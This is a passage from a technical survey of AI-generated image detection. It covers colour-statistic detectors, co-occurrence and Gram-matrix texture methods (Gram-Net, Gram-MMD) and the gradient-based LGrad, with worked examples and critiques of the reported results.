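Gram-Net's developers found that images were almost as easy to classify in greyscale as in colour. This is good evidence that a classifier doesn't need colour when its training and test images come from the same source. It doesn't show that colour is uninformative, because if texture and colour are each enough in such a test, removing one will barely change the score. A better test of colour's value is whether it helps when the other cues stop working.

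In *Secret Lies in Color*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 photographs with generated images. They found that the generated images had more vivid colours, with values bunched around certain levels, while the photographs' values were spread more evenly. They attribute the even spread to colour correction in cameras and phones.

To measure evenness, their detector adds random noise to many copies of an image, rounds each copy to 16 levels per colour (4 bits), and averages the copies to try to restore the original. The difference between this average and the original is the colour map.

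Suppose the levels are 16 apart and a pixel has the value 36, between 32 and 48. Rounding alone gives 32. If random noise of typical size 4 is added first, about 84% of the copies round to 32 and 16% to 48, so the average is 34.5, which is 1.5 too low. A pixel with the value 44 comes out 1.5 too high. Jia and colleagues derive that the error is roughly proportional to sin(2πx/s), where x is the value and s is the level spacing. The errors cancel across the image if the values are spread evenly between the levels, but add up if most of them are near 36.

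A network with only 1.4 million weights receives both the image and the colour map. Jia and colleagues trained it on ProGAN images and tested it on a set of GANs and two sets made up mostly of diffusion models. They also built FakeART, a benchmark on which detectors train on photographs, with fakes from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then face real paintings and images from seven diffusion models. Accuracy, in percent, depended on what the network received:

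| Input | GANs | Diffusion set of Ojha and colleagues | GenImage | FakeART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 95.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 56.9 |
| Colour map only | 78.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 59.3 |
| Both | 98.7 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 66.5 |

On the GANs, the network was already right 95.5% of the time without the map, and the map added 3.2 points. On FakeART, where the network did little better than guessing from the image alone, the map added 9.6 points, though two correct answers in three is still a poor score. This is what one would expect if colour is redundant in easy tests and useful in hard ones.

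Jia and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their scores. They state that the average error is zero only for evenly spread colours, but an image in which every value is exactly 32 would also have zero error. The formula responds to how values cluster within a span of 16 levels, whereas the vivid colours they noticed are a much broader pattern. Ordinary image files also already store 8 bits per colour, so rounding to 8 bits should leave almost no error to map. Yet adding an 8-bit map raised accuracy on FakeART from 56.9% to 63.9%, which is most of the gain they got with a 4-bit map. Some of the improvement may therefore have a cause other than uneven colour.

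### How the colour channels vary together

*CHROMA* (Sotelo, Gardella and Musé, 2026) uses a different form of McCloskey and Albright's second idea, that the channels of a fake are related in an unusual way. It slides a window of seven by seven pixels over an image and computes the correlation between each pair of channels inside it. The correlation is 1 when two channels rise and fall together, −1 when one rises as the other falls, and near 0 when they are unrelated. This gives three maps, one for each pair of channels.

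They compared several colour spaces, including Lab, which has one channel for lightness, one for green to red and one for blue to yellow. Distances between colours in Lab roughly match how different the colours look to people.

Sotelo and colleagues suspected Lab because of tests with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. Developers often adjust generators to score well on such measures. The researchers added faint noise to about 1,000 photographs, making it either identical in all three channels or independent in each. Independent noise breaks the relation between the channels. The two kinds of noise got very different LPIPS scores when added in YUV, another brightness-and-chrominance system, but almost the same scores in Lab. A generator tuned with such a measure would therefore get little correction for wrong relations between its Lab channels.

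The detector itself is a ResNet-50 that receives the RGB image with or without the maps. In a first experiment, its training fakes were 10,000 images from one diffusion model. In a second, Sotelo and colleagues added about 6,000 images from other generators, including 588 from StyleGAN2. Both versions faced the same 18 generators, five of them GANs. The table shows the average AUC in percent:

| Input | Five GANs, one training generator | All 18, one training generator | Five GANs, several training generators | All 18, several training generators |
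|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB image | 82.6 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| RGB image and RGB maps | 45.8 | 56.6 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| RGB image and Lab maps | 84.7 | 73.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

The RGB maps never raised these averages, and they lowered them considerably when training used only one generator. The Lab maps improved detection of GAN images in both experiments, and with several training generators they raised the AUC on StyleGAN3 from 58.0% to 86.5%. But across all 18 generators, the Lab maps raised the average only with the more varied training set.

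Two commercial systems account for most of this unevenness. With several training generators, the Lab maps lowered the AUC from 37.1% to 20.2% on DALL-E 3 and from 36.9% to 3.8% on Adobe Firefly. Without those two, the average would rise from 88.9% to 94.8%. Sotelo and colleagues suggest that these systems match natural colour better than others do, and also point to mismatches between the training and test photographs. The mismatches seem a likelier cause, because fakes that matched real photographs perfectly would produce an AUC near 50%. At 3.8%, the detector nearly always ranks a real photograph as more suspicious than a Firefly image, so the two groups clearly differ in what it measures, but in the opposite direction from the one it learned. The detector failed on DALL-E 3 even though the added training images included 1,000 from that system.

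Simpler colour measurements have done less well in a wider comparison. Qiu (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, rated 15 hand-designed image measurements on 18 test sets by how consistent they were across the sets and how well they separated real images from fake ones. Seven described colour, including average vividness, variation in hue and the correlation between red and green over the whole image. Five measurements passed both criteria, and all five measured texture, edges or noise. The consistency criterion may disadvantage colour measurements, since average vividness depends heavily on what the images in a set show. Each measurement also reduces an image to one number, whereas Sotelo and colleagues' maps keep the relation between channels at every position.

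## Gram-Net: classifying an image by feature correlations

Texture is the fine variation across a surface, such as the pores in skin or the strands in hair. Gram-Net, a detector from 2020, concentrates on texture, which the colour features of Li, Li and colleagues partly measured. It is a ResNet with extra branches that measure how strongly pairs of visual patterns occur together across the whole image. Its developers began with an older measure of texture, the co-occurrence matrix.

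### Counting pairs of pixel values

In its basic form, a co-occurrence matrix counts pairs of pixel values. For a greyscale image it has 256 rows and 256 columns. The cell in row i and column j holds the number of places where one pixel has the value i and the pixel d steps away has the value j.

In the row of pixels [10, 12, 10, 12, 10], the pairs one step apart are (10, 12) and (12, 10), which occur twice each. The pairs two steps apart are (10, 10), which occurs twice, and (12, 12), which occurs once. The table of pair counts changes with distance, so tables for several distances together describe how coarse a pattern is.

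*Co-occurrence Based Texture Synthesis* (2020) traces the idea to the vision researcher Julesz, who conjectured in 1962 that people tell textures apart at a glance by such pair statistics. The conjecture fails in some cases, because distinct images can have identical pair counts.

The statistic that matters most for Gram-Net is contrast. Liu, Qi and Torr (2020), in *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection In the Wild*, compute it from the tables for four directions (right, down, left and up):

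$$C_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j=0}^{255}\;\sum_{\theta} |i-j|^2\, P_d^{\theta}(i,j)$$

Here P is the co-occurrence matrix for distance d and direction θ, and N is the total number of cells, 256 × 256 × 4. In the example, every pair one step apart has a squared difference of 4 and every pair two steps apart has 0, so the row has contrast at distance 1 and none at distance 2. Because N counts cells and not pixel pairs, C is informative only for comparing sets with the same number of pixels.

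### A detector that sees only the counts

Nataraj, Mohammed and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices*, built a detector that takes only these tables as input. They computed one table each for red, green and blue, stacked the three like the colour channels of an image, and trained a small convolutional network on the stack.

It labelled 99.71% of held-out images correctly on a CycleGAN collection and 99.37% on a StarGAN collection. A version trained on CycleGAN scored 99.49% on StarGAN, and one trained on StarGAN scored 93.42% on CycleGAN. The 93.42% figure is more informative because the CycleGAN collection is balanced between real and fake images. In the StarGAN collection, 17,991 of the 19,990 images are fakes, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 90%.

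In a harder test, Nataraj and colleagues held out one category of CycleGAN images at a time and trained on the rest. Their detector's average accuracy was 97.84%, against 95.07% for the best of three earlier methods. Most of that lead came from landscapes converted from summer to winter or the reverse, where their detector scored 99.72% and the others scored between 61% and 77%. Their detector did worst on building façades, at 80.63%, possibly because the originals were JPEG files.

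Compression seriously weakens this approach. A detector trained on uncompressed images fell to 74.5% at JPEG quality 95, a mild setting, and to 64.46% at quality 75. JPEG slightly changes almost all pixel values, which moves pairs into neighbouring cells of the table. Training on compressed images raised the scores to 93.78% and 87.31%.

*Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images* (2020) extended the method to identify which GAN generated an image. It also used tables computed on small patches to mark the generated regions. *Multi-Feature Fusion Approach for Generative AI Images Detection* (2026) combines 72 numbers derived from co-occurrence counts with other texture measurements and with features from CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and their captions.

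### Texture contrast in real and generated images

Liu, Qi and Torr measured contrast on patches of facial skin. The real faces came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, and the fakes came from StyleGAN and ProGAN models trained on that collection. The gap is the percentage by which the fakes fall short of the photographs:

| Distance (pixels) | CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN | Gap | ProGAN | Gap |
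|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.68 | 4.92 | 43% | 6.45 | 26% |
| 2 | 12.37 | 8.84 | 29% | 11.43 | 8% |
| 5 | 61.52 | 47.40 | 23% | 58.20 | 5% |
| 10 | 117.94 | 93.79 | 20% | 112.28 | 5% |
| 15 | 181.30 | 146.33 | 19% | 172.72 | 5% |
| 20 | 237.30 | 193.49 | 18% | 226.40 | 5% |

The fakes have less contrast at every distance. Liu, Qi and Torr suggest that convolutional generators correlate nearby pixels and so cannot produce differences as strong as those in real skin. The contrast gap between real and fake images is widest for neighbouring pixels, which fits the effect of upsampling.

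The relative gap shrinks as the distance grows, but contrast at long distances survives editing better. Liu, Qi and Torr shrank images, blurred them or added noise, and measured how well the images' contrast before editing correlated with their contrast afterwards. The correlation moved closer to 1 as the distance increased. Noise changes long-distance contrast proportionally less because adding independent noise of standard deviation 3 to every pixel raises the expected squared difference between any two pixels by 2 × 3² = 18, however far apart they are. An average squared difference of 10 between close neighbours becomes 28, while one of 200 between distant pixels becomes 218.

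A detector therefore faces a trade-off, because the measurements that change least under editing are those on which real and fake images differ least. The correlation also measures whether an image keeps its own contrast, which is easier than preserving the difference between real and fake images. If contrast varies between faces by much more than 5%, the correlation can be close to 1 even though ProGAN's 5% gap is too small to classify single images.

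The real faces in this comparison come from CelebA-HQ, which Karras and colleagues made from web pictures, some as small as 43 by 55 pixels. They used one neural network to remove JPEG damage and another, trained adversarially, to enlarge each picture fourfold. They then ranked all 202,599 results with a measure that penalises blur and kept the best 30,000. The contrast of 8.68 therefore describes cleaned and selected images, not photographs in general. Both GANs were trained on the same collection, though, so their lower contrast still reflects detail that they failed to reproduce.

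BigGAN's pictures of objects also had less contrast than ImageNet photographs, by 30% at distance 1 and 4% at distance 20. Later work has made it harder to treat weak texture as a general sign of generation:

- *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) found significant differences between real images and those of five generators in four co-occurrence statistics taken together. BigGAN's differences were the largest, and Stable Diffusion's images had lower contrast than real ones, though the two groups partly overlapped.
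- *Look Closer* (2026) measured how evenly the counts are spread over a table built from brightness changes. The ratio of the averages for real and generated images was about 1.35 for two diffusion systems, DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, but 0.92 for a third, Wukong. The groups overlapped so much that no single threshold would work.
- *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared four recent generators on the same prompts. Two of them, HiDream and HunyuanImage, tended to deviate from the average in opposite directions on several contrast statistics.

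The direction of the difference thus depends on the generator, so a detector that has learned from GAN images that low contrast means fake could be wrong about some diffusion models. Compression and resizing also alter these statistics, so the sources of the real images matter too. On *TRIG* (2026), a broader measure of texture realism, two sets of real photographs still had higher typical scores than the generated sets, which included images from BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL.

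### What people and classifiers look at

Liu, Qi and Torr compared people with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on three pairings of real and generated faces. One pairing used FFHQ, a second collection of high-quality face photographs. The 20 participants first saw the 10,000 real and 10,000 fake training images. Each then judged 1,000 new images with no time limit, taking about five seconds per image.

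They also trained and tested the ResNet on patches of skin from the left cheek, which contain little shape. They used the patches as they were, in greyscale, and after a filter that flattens small variations while keeping strong edges and colours. Accuracy in percent:

| Judge and input | StyleGAN and CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN and FFHQ | ProGAN and CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, whole face | 75.15 | 63.90 | 79.13 |
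| ResNet, whole face | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.99 |
| ResNet, cheek | 99.93 | 99.61 | 99.96 |
| ResNet, greyscale cheek | 99.76 | 99.47 | 99.94 |
| ResNet, smoothed cheek | 78.64 | 76.84 | 72.02 |

People said they looked for mismatched eyes, irregular teeth and garbled letters. Maps of the regions that most influenced the ResNet highlighted skin and hair instead, and obvious faults such as mismatched earrings contributed little to its decisions.

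The classifier lost between 21 and 28 points when the filter removed fine detail, so most of its evidence was in that detail. But the filter removes both the pixel-level traces of upsampling and the look of skin, so the experiment cannot show which of them the ResNet used. The classifier still scored well over 50% on the smoothed patches, so some evidence survived in the edges, the colours or the gradual changes in brightness.

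### The Gram matrix

Co-occurrence matrices compare pixel values. A Gram matrix compares the responses of a neural network's filters. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced it as a description of texture. They passed a picture through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and took the feature maps of several layers. For each layer they computed

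$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where F_ik is the response of feature map i at position k. Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four positions each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Map 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying map 1 by itself gives 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5, and map 2 by itself gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 11. Multiplying one by the other gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. The Gram matrix is

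$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each diagonal entry measures how strongly one map responds overall, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two maps respond in the same places. If map 1 detected fine vertical lines and map 2 detected fine horizontal ones, a large entry for that pair would suggest a crosshatched surface.

Shuffling the positions into the order 3, 1, 4, 2 turns map 1 into [2, 1, 0, 0] and map 2 into [1, 1, 3, 0]. The sums are 4 + 1 = 5, 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 and 2 + 1 = 3, so G has not changed. It records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

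If only map 2 is reordered, to [3, 1, 1, 0], the off-diagonal value rises from 3 to 5. An ordinary ResNet may lose this information because it averages each feature map over the image just before classifying, and the averages here are 0.75 and 1.25 in both cases. The averages would reflect the change only if an earlier layer had learned a feature for the combination.

Gatys and colleagues tested the description by starting from random noise and adjusting its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a texture photograph. With enough layers, the result was almost indistinguishable from the original. The procedure failed when the VGG network had random weights, so it depends on both the learned filters and the Gram matrix calculation.

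Besides texture, Gram matrices from deep layers retain most of the information about what a picture shows, although Liu, Qi and Torr describe the Gram matrix as discarding both spatial information and content. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the objects in ImageNet photographs from the Gram matrix of VGG's last pooling layer. Its top five guesses included the right answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

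Gram matrices also only partly match human ideas of texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices from 12 networks for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped or woven. They grouped the pictures by matrix similarity and compared the groups with the human classes. The best groupings recovered about 2.7 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 5.5.

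### Whether Gram matrices capture long-range texture

Liu, Qi and Torr chose the Gram matrix because they wanted a detector to use the long-range texture that survives editing. Each unit in a convolutional network responds to a limited region of the image, which in practice is smaller than the network's layout allows. They argue that a Gram matrix can extract long-range texture despite this limit, because each of its entries sums over the whole feature map.

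The sum covers the whole image, but each term multiplies two responses at the same position, so no term relates responses at different positions. This is why, in the shuffling example, an image with the same local responses in a different arrangement has the same matrix.

Berger and Memisevic had demonstrated this limit four years earlier in *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016). When they used the method of Gatys and colleagues to generate textures from a photograph of a brick wall, the bricks did not line up. Deeper layers respond to larger regions, but the result stayed mostly unstructured even when they included a layer whose units covered the whole picture. *High resolution neural texture synthesis with long range constraints* (2020) also calls this a strong limitation of the method.

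Berger and Memisevic fixed this by shifting one feature map before multiplying. In the example, multiplying each value of map 1 by the value of map 2 one step to its right gives 0 + 0 + 6 = 6. After the shuffle it gives 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, so this version responds to the arrangement. They relate it to the co-occurrence matrix, which also compares values at a chosen distance. Gram-Net uses the unshifted version, so its matrices don't compare values at a chosen distance, as the 20-pixel contrast that motivated them does.

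Gram-Net's developers offer one piece of direct evidence for the long-range claim. They reconstructed images that would produce the same internal features as a given face, and the patterns in Gram-Net's reconstructions were larger than those in the ResNet's. The difference fits their account, but it was judged by eye. A simpler explanation might be that the Gram matrix sums over thousands of positions, which averages out random disturbances and makes a weak but consistent local trace easier to detect.

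### How Gram-Net is built

Gram-Net adds six branches, called Gram blocks, to a ResNet-18. One works on the input image and the others on the feature maps just before each step at which the ResNet shrinks them. Each block does the following:

1. A convolution turns the feature maps at that depth into 32 maps.
2. The block computes their Gram matrix, a 32 by 32 table with 528 distinct values.
3. Two more convolutions process the table as though it were a small picture, and a pooling step reduces the result to a short list of numbers.

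The network joins the lists from all six blocks to the ResNet's own final features and classifies the image from both. These additions increase the time per image on a graphics card from 2.35 milliseconds for the plain ResNet to 2.40 for Gram-Net. The co-occurrence detector takes 8.68 milliseconds, mostly to compute its tables.

Liu, Qi and Torr trained each detector on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated faces, resized at random to between 64 and 256 pixels across. They compared Gram-Net with a plain ResNet-18 and with the co-occurrence method of Nataraj and colleagues, rebuilt on the same ResNet-18. They ran every experiment five times with different random splits of the data and reported a ± figure for the spread without defining it.

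### Results on edited images

The main test used images 512 pixels across, either unedited or edited in one of five ways. The next table gives accuracy in percent for detectors trained on StyleGAN fakes and CelebA-HQ photographs. Two columns show results on StyleGAN and two on ProGAN, whose images were not in the training data.

| Test images | ResNet, StyleGAN | Gram-Net, StyleGAN | ResNet, ProGAN | Gram-Net, ProGAN |
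|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.73 ± 3.60 | 99.10 ± 1.36 | 93.74 ± 3.03 | 98.54 ± 1.27 |
| Shrunk to 64 pixels | 85.10 ± 6.22 | 95.84 ± 1.98 | 77.75 ± 4.82 | 82.40 ± 6.30 |
| JPEG | 96.68 ± 3.50 | 99.05 ± 1.37 | 89.35 ± 1.50 | 94.65 ± 3.28 |
| JPEG and shrunk | 83.33 ± 5.95 | 92.39 ± 2.66 | 69.35 ± 3.25 | 79.77 ± 6.13 |
| Blurred | 79.48 ± 8.70 | 94.20 ± 5.57 | 78.06 ± 7.57 | 91.96 ± 4.78 |
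| Noise added | 87.92 ± 6.16 | 92.47 ± 4.52 | 82.65 ± 2.37 | 88.29 ± 3.44 |

Gram-Net scored higher than the ResNet in all twelve comparisons, by about 7 points on average for each GAN. The gain was largest on blurred images, at around 14 points, and small on unedited images, where the ResNet had little room to improve.

The advantage was smaller in the other direction. When trained on ProGAN fakes, Gram-Net averaged 92.3% on ProGAN and 87.5% on StyleGAN, while the ResNet averaged 89.5% and 86.0%. Liu, Qi and Torr attribute this partly to ProGAN's contrast, which is closer to that of real faces. Their scores contain two exceptions to their claim that Gram-Net beat the other methods in every setting. When both detectors were trained and tested on StyleGAN and FFHQ, the ResNet scored higher on blurred images, at 75.60 ± 10.75 against 70.99 ± 6.07. After training on ProGAN, the two scored almost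 the same on noisy StyleGAN images.

The co-occurrence detector averaged 70.5% on StyleGAN and 61.8% on ProGAN, far below the 99% that Nataraj and colleagues measured on other GANs. One reason may be that the detectors here were trained on resized images of varying sizes. Resizing creates new pixel values by averaging old ones, which disturbs the detector's counts of pixel pairs.

### Results on unseen GANs and other photographs

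Liu, Qi and Torr also tested the trained detectors on images from other generators. DCGAN and DRAGAN make faces 64 pixels across, and StarGAN changes attributes such as hair colour in existing photographs. BigGAN makes images of the objects and animals in ImageNet, so that test changes the subject as well as the generator. For another test, they added eight Gram blocks to the discriminator of a trained StyleGAN and continued its training, so that the generator trained against a discriminator that also used feature correlations.

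As a rough check for chance variation, the last column of the table shows each gain divided by its standard error, with the ± figures taken as standard deviations over five independent runs. Values below 2 could easily arise by chance.

| Training data | Test data | ResNet (%) | Gram-Net (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | DCGAN, CelebA | 75.11 ± 8.10 | 81.65 ± 3.51 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
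| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | DRAGAN, CelebA | 65.53 ± 8.20 | 76.40 ± 6.06 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | StarGAN, CelebA | 64.04 ± 7.69 | 74.96 ± 4.90 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | BigGAN, ImageNet | 71.93 ± 2.09 | 80.29 ± 3.20 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN with Gram blocks, CelebA-HQ | 80.55 ± 6.37 | 93.35 ± 2.25 | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN, FFHQ | 75.45 ± 7.01 | 77.69 ± 6.49 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
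| ProGAN, CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN, FFHQ | 54.44 ± 3.64 | 59.57 ± 8.07 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| StyleGAN, FFHQ | StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | 80.14 ± 7.47 | 80.72 ± 6.02 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The five runs reuse images from the same collections, so they are not fully independent, and the ratios are probably too high. Still, the gains on BigGAN and the retrained StyleGAN look reliable, and those on DRAGAN and StarGAN are probably real. The last three rows, where the real photographs come from a different collection than in training, show no reliable gain.

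Retraining StyleGAN with Gram blocks in its discriminator lowered Gram-Net's accuracy from 99.10% to 93.35% and the ResNet's from 96.73% to 80.55%. The generator therefore did not learn to remove the traces that Gram-Net uses. This is a mild attack, though, because the generator trained against a discriminator that was learning alongside it. Someone with a copy of the finished Gram-Net could train a generator against it directly.

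### How independent the tests were

Liu, Qi and Torr used images from some of the "unseen" GANs to choose the final detector. They kept the version from training with the best average across all the settings on a validation set, a small group of images held back for comparing versions. Gram-Net's validation set had 800 images, 100 from each of eight sources: DCGAN, StarGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, and the real collections CelebA, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ.

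A detector trained on StyleGAN saw no images from DCGAN, StarGAN or ProGAN in training, but the validation set used to choose which weights to report included such images. A user facing a new generator would not have images from it to validate on, so the scores on these three GANs are probably somewhat too high. The comparison with the ResNet is less affected if the ResNet's weights were chosen the same way. The validation set had no DRAGAN images, but it did include images from CelebA, the source of the real faces in the DRAGAN test. It had no images from BigGAN or ImageNet, so the 80.29% on BigGAN is the cleanest result on an unseen generator.

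Image size is another problem in the three low-resolution tests. The fakes kept their original sizes of 64 or 128 pixels, while the real faces were 178 pixels across. If a detector's score depends on image size, this difference could raise or lower its accuracy even if the textures were the same. The Gram matrix could plausibly introduce such a dependence, because the paper's formula sums over positions without dividing by their number, so larger images have larger entries. The random resizing in training should reduce the problem, because it gave real and fake images the same range of sizes.

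Liu, Qi and Torr trained a ResNet to tell 10,000 CelebA-HQ photographs from 10,000 FFHQ photographs, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. This experiment does the most to limit the texture argument, because it shows that two collections of real faces are as easy to separate as real faces and GAN faces. A likely reason is that neural networks were used to clean up and enlarge the CelebA-HQ images, though the collections also differ in their subjects and sources.

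A detector trained on CelebA-HQ may therefore learn what that collection looks like and mistake other photographs for fakes. The accuracies between 54% and 78% on FFHQ fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the paper gives only overall accuracy. Separate accuracies for real and fake images would show whether the detectors were rejecting genuine FFHQ photographs or accepting StyleGAN's imitations of them.

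The supplementary file to the Gram-Net paper adds a test on CycleGAN images that leaves one category out of the training data at a time. Gram-Net, here built on a ResNet-50, averaged 98.49%, against 97.2% for the spectrum classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained with AutoGAN. Nearly all of that lead came from satellite maps, where Gram-Net scored 98.86% and the spectrum classifier 78.6%. The two methods also used different base networks.

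The file also claims an advantage over the spectrum classifier, which failed when the training and test GANs upsampled differently. It cites Gram-Net's good scores when trained on StyleGAN and tested on ProGAN, or the reverse, and says that StyleGAN uses nearest-neighbour upsampling and ProGAN uses transposed convolution. But ProGAN also uses nearest-neighbour upsampling, and StyleGAN differs mainly in smoothing the result, so these scores are weak evidence that Gram-Net can handle a real change in upsampling. Its resistance to compression also did not carry over to a wider range of generators. *Look Closer* lists Gram-Net at 65.40% on average after JPEG compression across 16 generators, including many diffusion models.

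### Measuring realism with Gram matrices

Gram matrices have also found a use in judging how realistic a whole set of generated images is. Napolitano and Nguyen (2026), in *Gram-MMD*, pass each image through a pretrained network, compute the Gram matrix of one middle layer, and divide by the number of positions so that images of different sizes are comparable. Half of a Gram matrix mirrors the other half, so they keep one half and the diagonal as a list of numbers. They then measure how far a set of such lists lies from the lists of a reference set of real photographs, with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

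$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

x and x′ are two images from the reference set, and y and y′ are two images from the set under test. The function k is 1 when two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. If each set is tightly clustered and the clusters are far apart, the result approaches 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

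To choose a network and layer, Napolitano and Nguyen damaged 50 photographs in 20 ways at ten levels of severity and checked whether the distance rose with the damage. They tried 780 configurations. VAE encoders gave the most reliable results, and VGG-19, which Gatys and colleagues used, appeared only once among the 20 best configurations.

They compared their measure with CMMD, which applies the same distance to CLIP features. In one test, people had rated 480 AI-generated images for realness from 0 to 100. The Gram-based distance fell as the ratings rose, over the whole range. CMMD followed the ratings only up to about 60 and did not distinguish more realistic groups from less realistic ones above that. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so its features mainly describe what an image shows, while realistic images differ from one another in other ways.

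Another test used photographs of real streets as the reference. Computer-rendered street scenes had a smaller CMMD distance from the reference (0.494) than real photographs of cars in other settings (0.517). With Gram-MMD, the real car photographs were closer, by a factor of about 97. But both Gram-MMD distances were below 0.00000001 on a scale that runs up to 2, so the order is more meaningful than the factor. Gram-MMD also did better in a third test, on 10,125 deliberately damaged pictures. But the paper describes high ratings as meaning heavy damage in one place and light damage in another, so the direction of that result is hard to check.

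Gram-MMD compares one set of images with another and does not classify single images. Like the contrast measurements, it depends on the choice of real photographs. Napolitano and Nguyen point out that a set of real pictures can get a large distance if it covers only a small part of the reference set's variety.

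## LGrad: classifying an image by a network's gradients

Gram-Net adds feature correlations to a classifier that still receives the image. LGrad, short for *Learning on Gradients*, gives its classifier only the gradient of a second, pretrained network's output with respect to the image. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wanted an input that contains little of what the picture shows, so that a classifier trained on one GAN's horses would have less to memorise and might still work on sofas, faces, or another GAN's images.

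### From image to gradient map

The second network is the transformation model, and its weights never change. LGrad handles an image I in five steps:

1. Feed I to the transformation model M, which returns an output l = M(I) of one or more numbers.
2. Add those numbers into a single total.
3. Compute the input gradient of that total:

$$G = \frac{\partial\, \text{sum}(M(I))}{\partial I}$$

4. Rescale G so that its values run from 0 to 255, like those of an ordinary picture.
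5. Feed the rescaled map to a ResNet-50, which labels it real or fake.

G has the same width, height and three colour channels as the image. If G's red value at a pixel is 0.02, slightly raising that pixel's red value in the image raises the total by about 0.02 times the increase. LGrad trains only the ResNet-50, using gradient maps of real photographs and ProGAN fakes. Test images go through the same transformation model as training images.

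The meaning of the total depends on the transformation model. With a GAN's discriminator, the total is the realness score, and G is the same signal that guides the generator during training. At the equilibrium that Goodfellow and colleagues described, G would be zero everywhere, because every image would get the same score. Li, Li and colleagues found that discriminators make poor detectors, but LGrad uses only how the score changes with the pixels, not the score itself.

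An object classifier such as VGG16 outputs one score per category, and the sum of these scores has no natural meaning. The scores have to be raw because probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), a later benchmark that includes LGrad, gives a GAN discriminator as its example of a transformation model.

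Step 4 may also discard information. If each map is rescaled to 0–255 using its own lowest and highest values, gradients of −0.02, 0 and 0.02 become 0, 127.5 and 255, and so do gradients ten times as large. The classifier then receives the pattern of sensitivity across the image but not its overall strength.

### Why the picture mostly drops out

An image's gradient keeps information about how a network's output responds to small changes in each pixel. For example, let M = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) be a network with two input pixels, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For the pixels (7, 3), the output is 4. Raising x₁ slightly raises the output by the same amount, and raising x₂ slightly lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, −1). For (3, 7), the difference is negative, so the output stays at 0 under any small change and the gradient is (0, 0).

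Adding 100 to both pixels turns (7, 3) into (107, 103) but leaves the gradient at (1, −1), because the gradient depends only on whether the unit is active. Raising the contrast to (200, 3) also leaves the gradient unchanged.

Suppose five units each compare a pixel in a row of six with its right-hand neighbour in this way, and the network adds up their outputs. Every active unit then contributes 1 to the gradient at its left pixel and −1 to the gradient at its right one. A unit whose output is exactly 0 counts as inactive.

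| Row | Pixel values | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall in brightness | 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Same row, 100 brighter | 109, 108, 106, 105, 103, 102 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Fall, then rise | 9, 8, 6, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 |
| Copied pairs | 9, 9, 6, 6, 2, 2 | 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 |
| Copied pairs after smoothing | 9, 8.25, 6.75, 5, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 |

Where brightness falls steadily along a row, the contributions cancel and the map is zero. The map is non-zero at the ends of the row and at the darkest pixel, where brightness starts to rise. Nearest-neighbour copying produces an alternating pattern that the steady rows lack, so the map can remove the scene while keeping a trace of upsampling. But StyleGAN's [1, 2, 1] smoothing removes the alternation by making brightness in the copied row fall at every step. Units this simple would therefore miss StyleGAN's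 fakes. Detecting them requires filters that respond to subtler regularities, which is a reason to expect more from a network trained to separate photographs from generated images.

These rows are an illustration, and a real transformation model has many layers and millions of weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied input gradients as a way of explaining a network's decisions, and they worked out two cases that help connect the illustration to a real model. One is a purely linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the image. LGrad would be useless with such a network because every photograph and every fake would have the same map.

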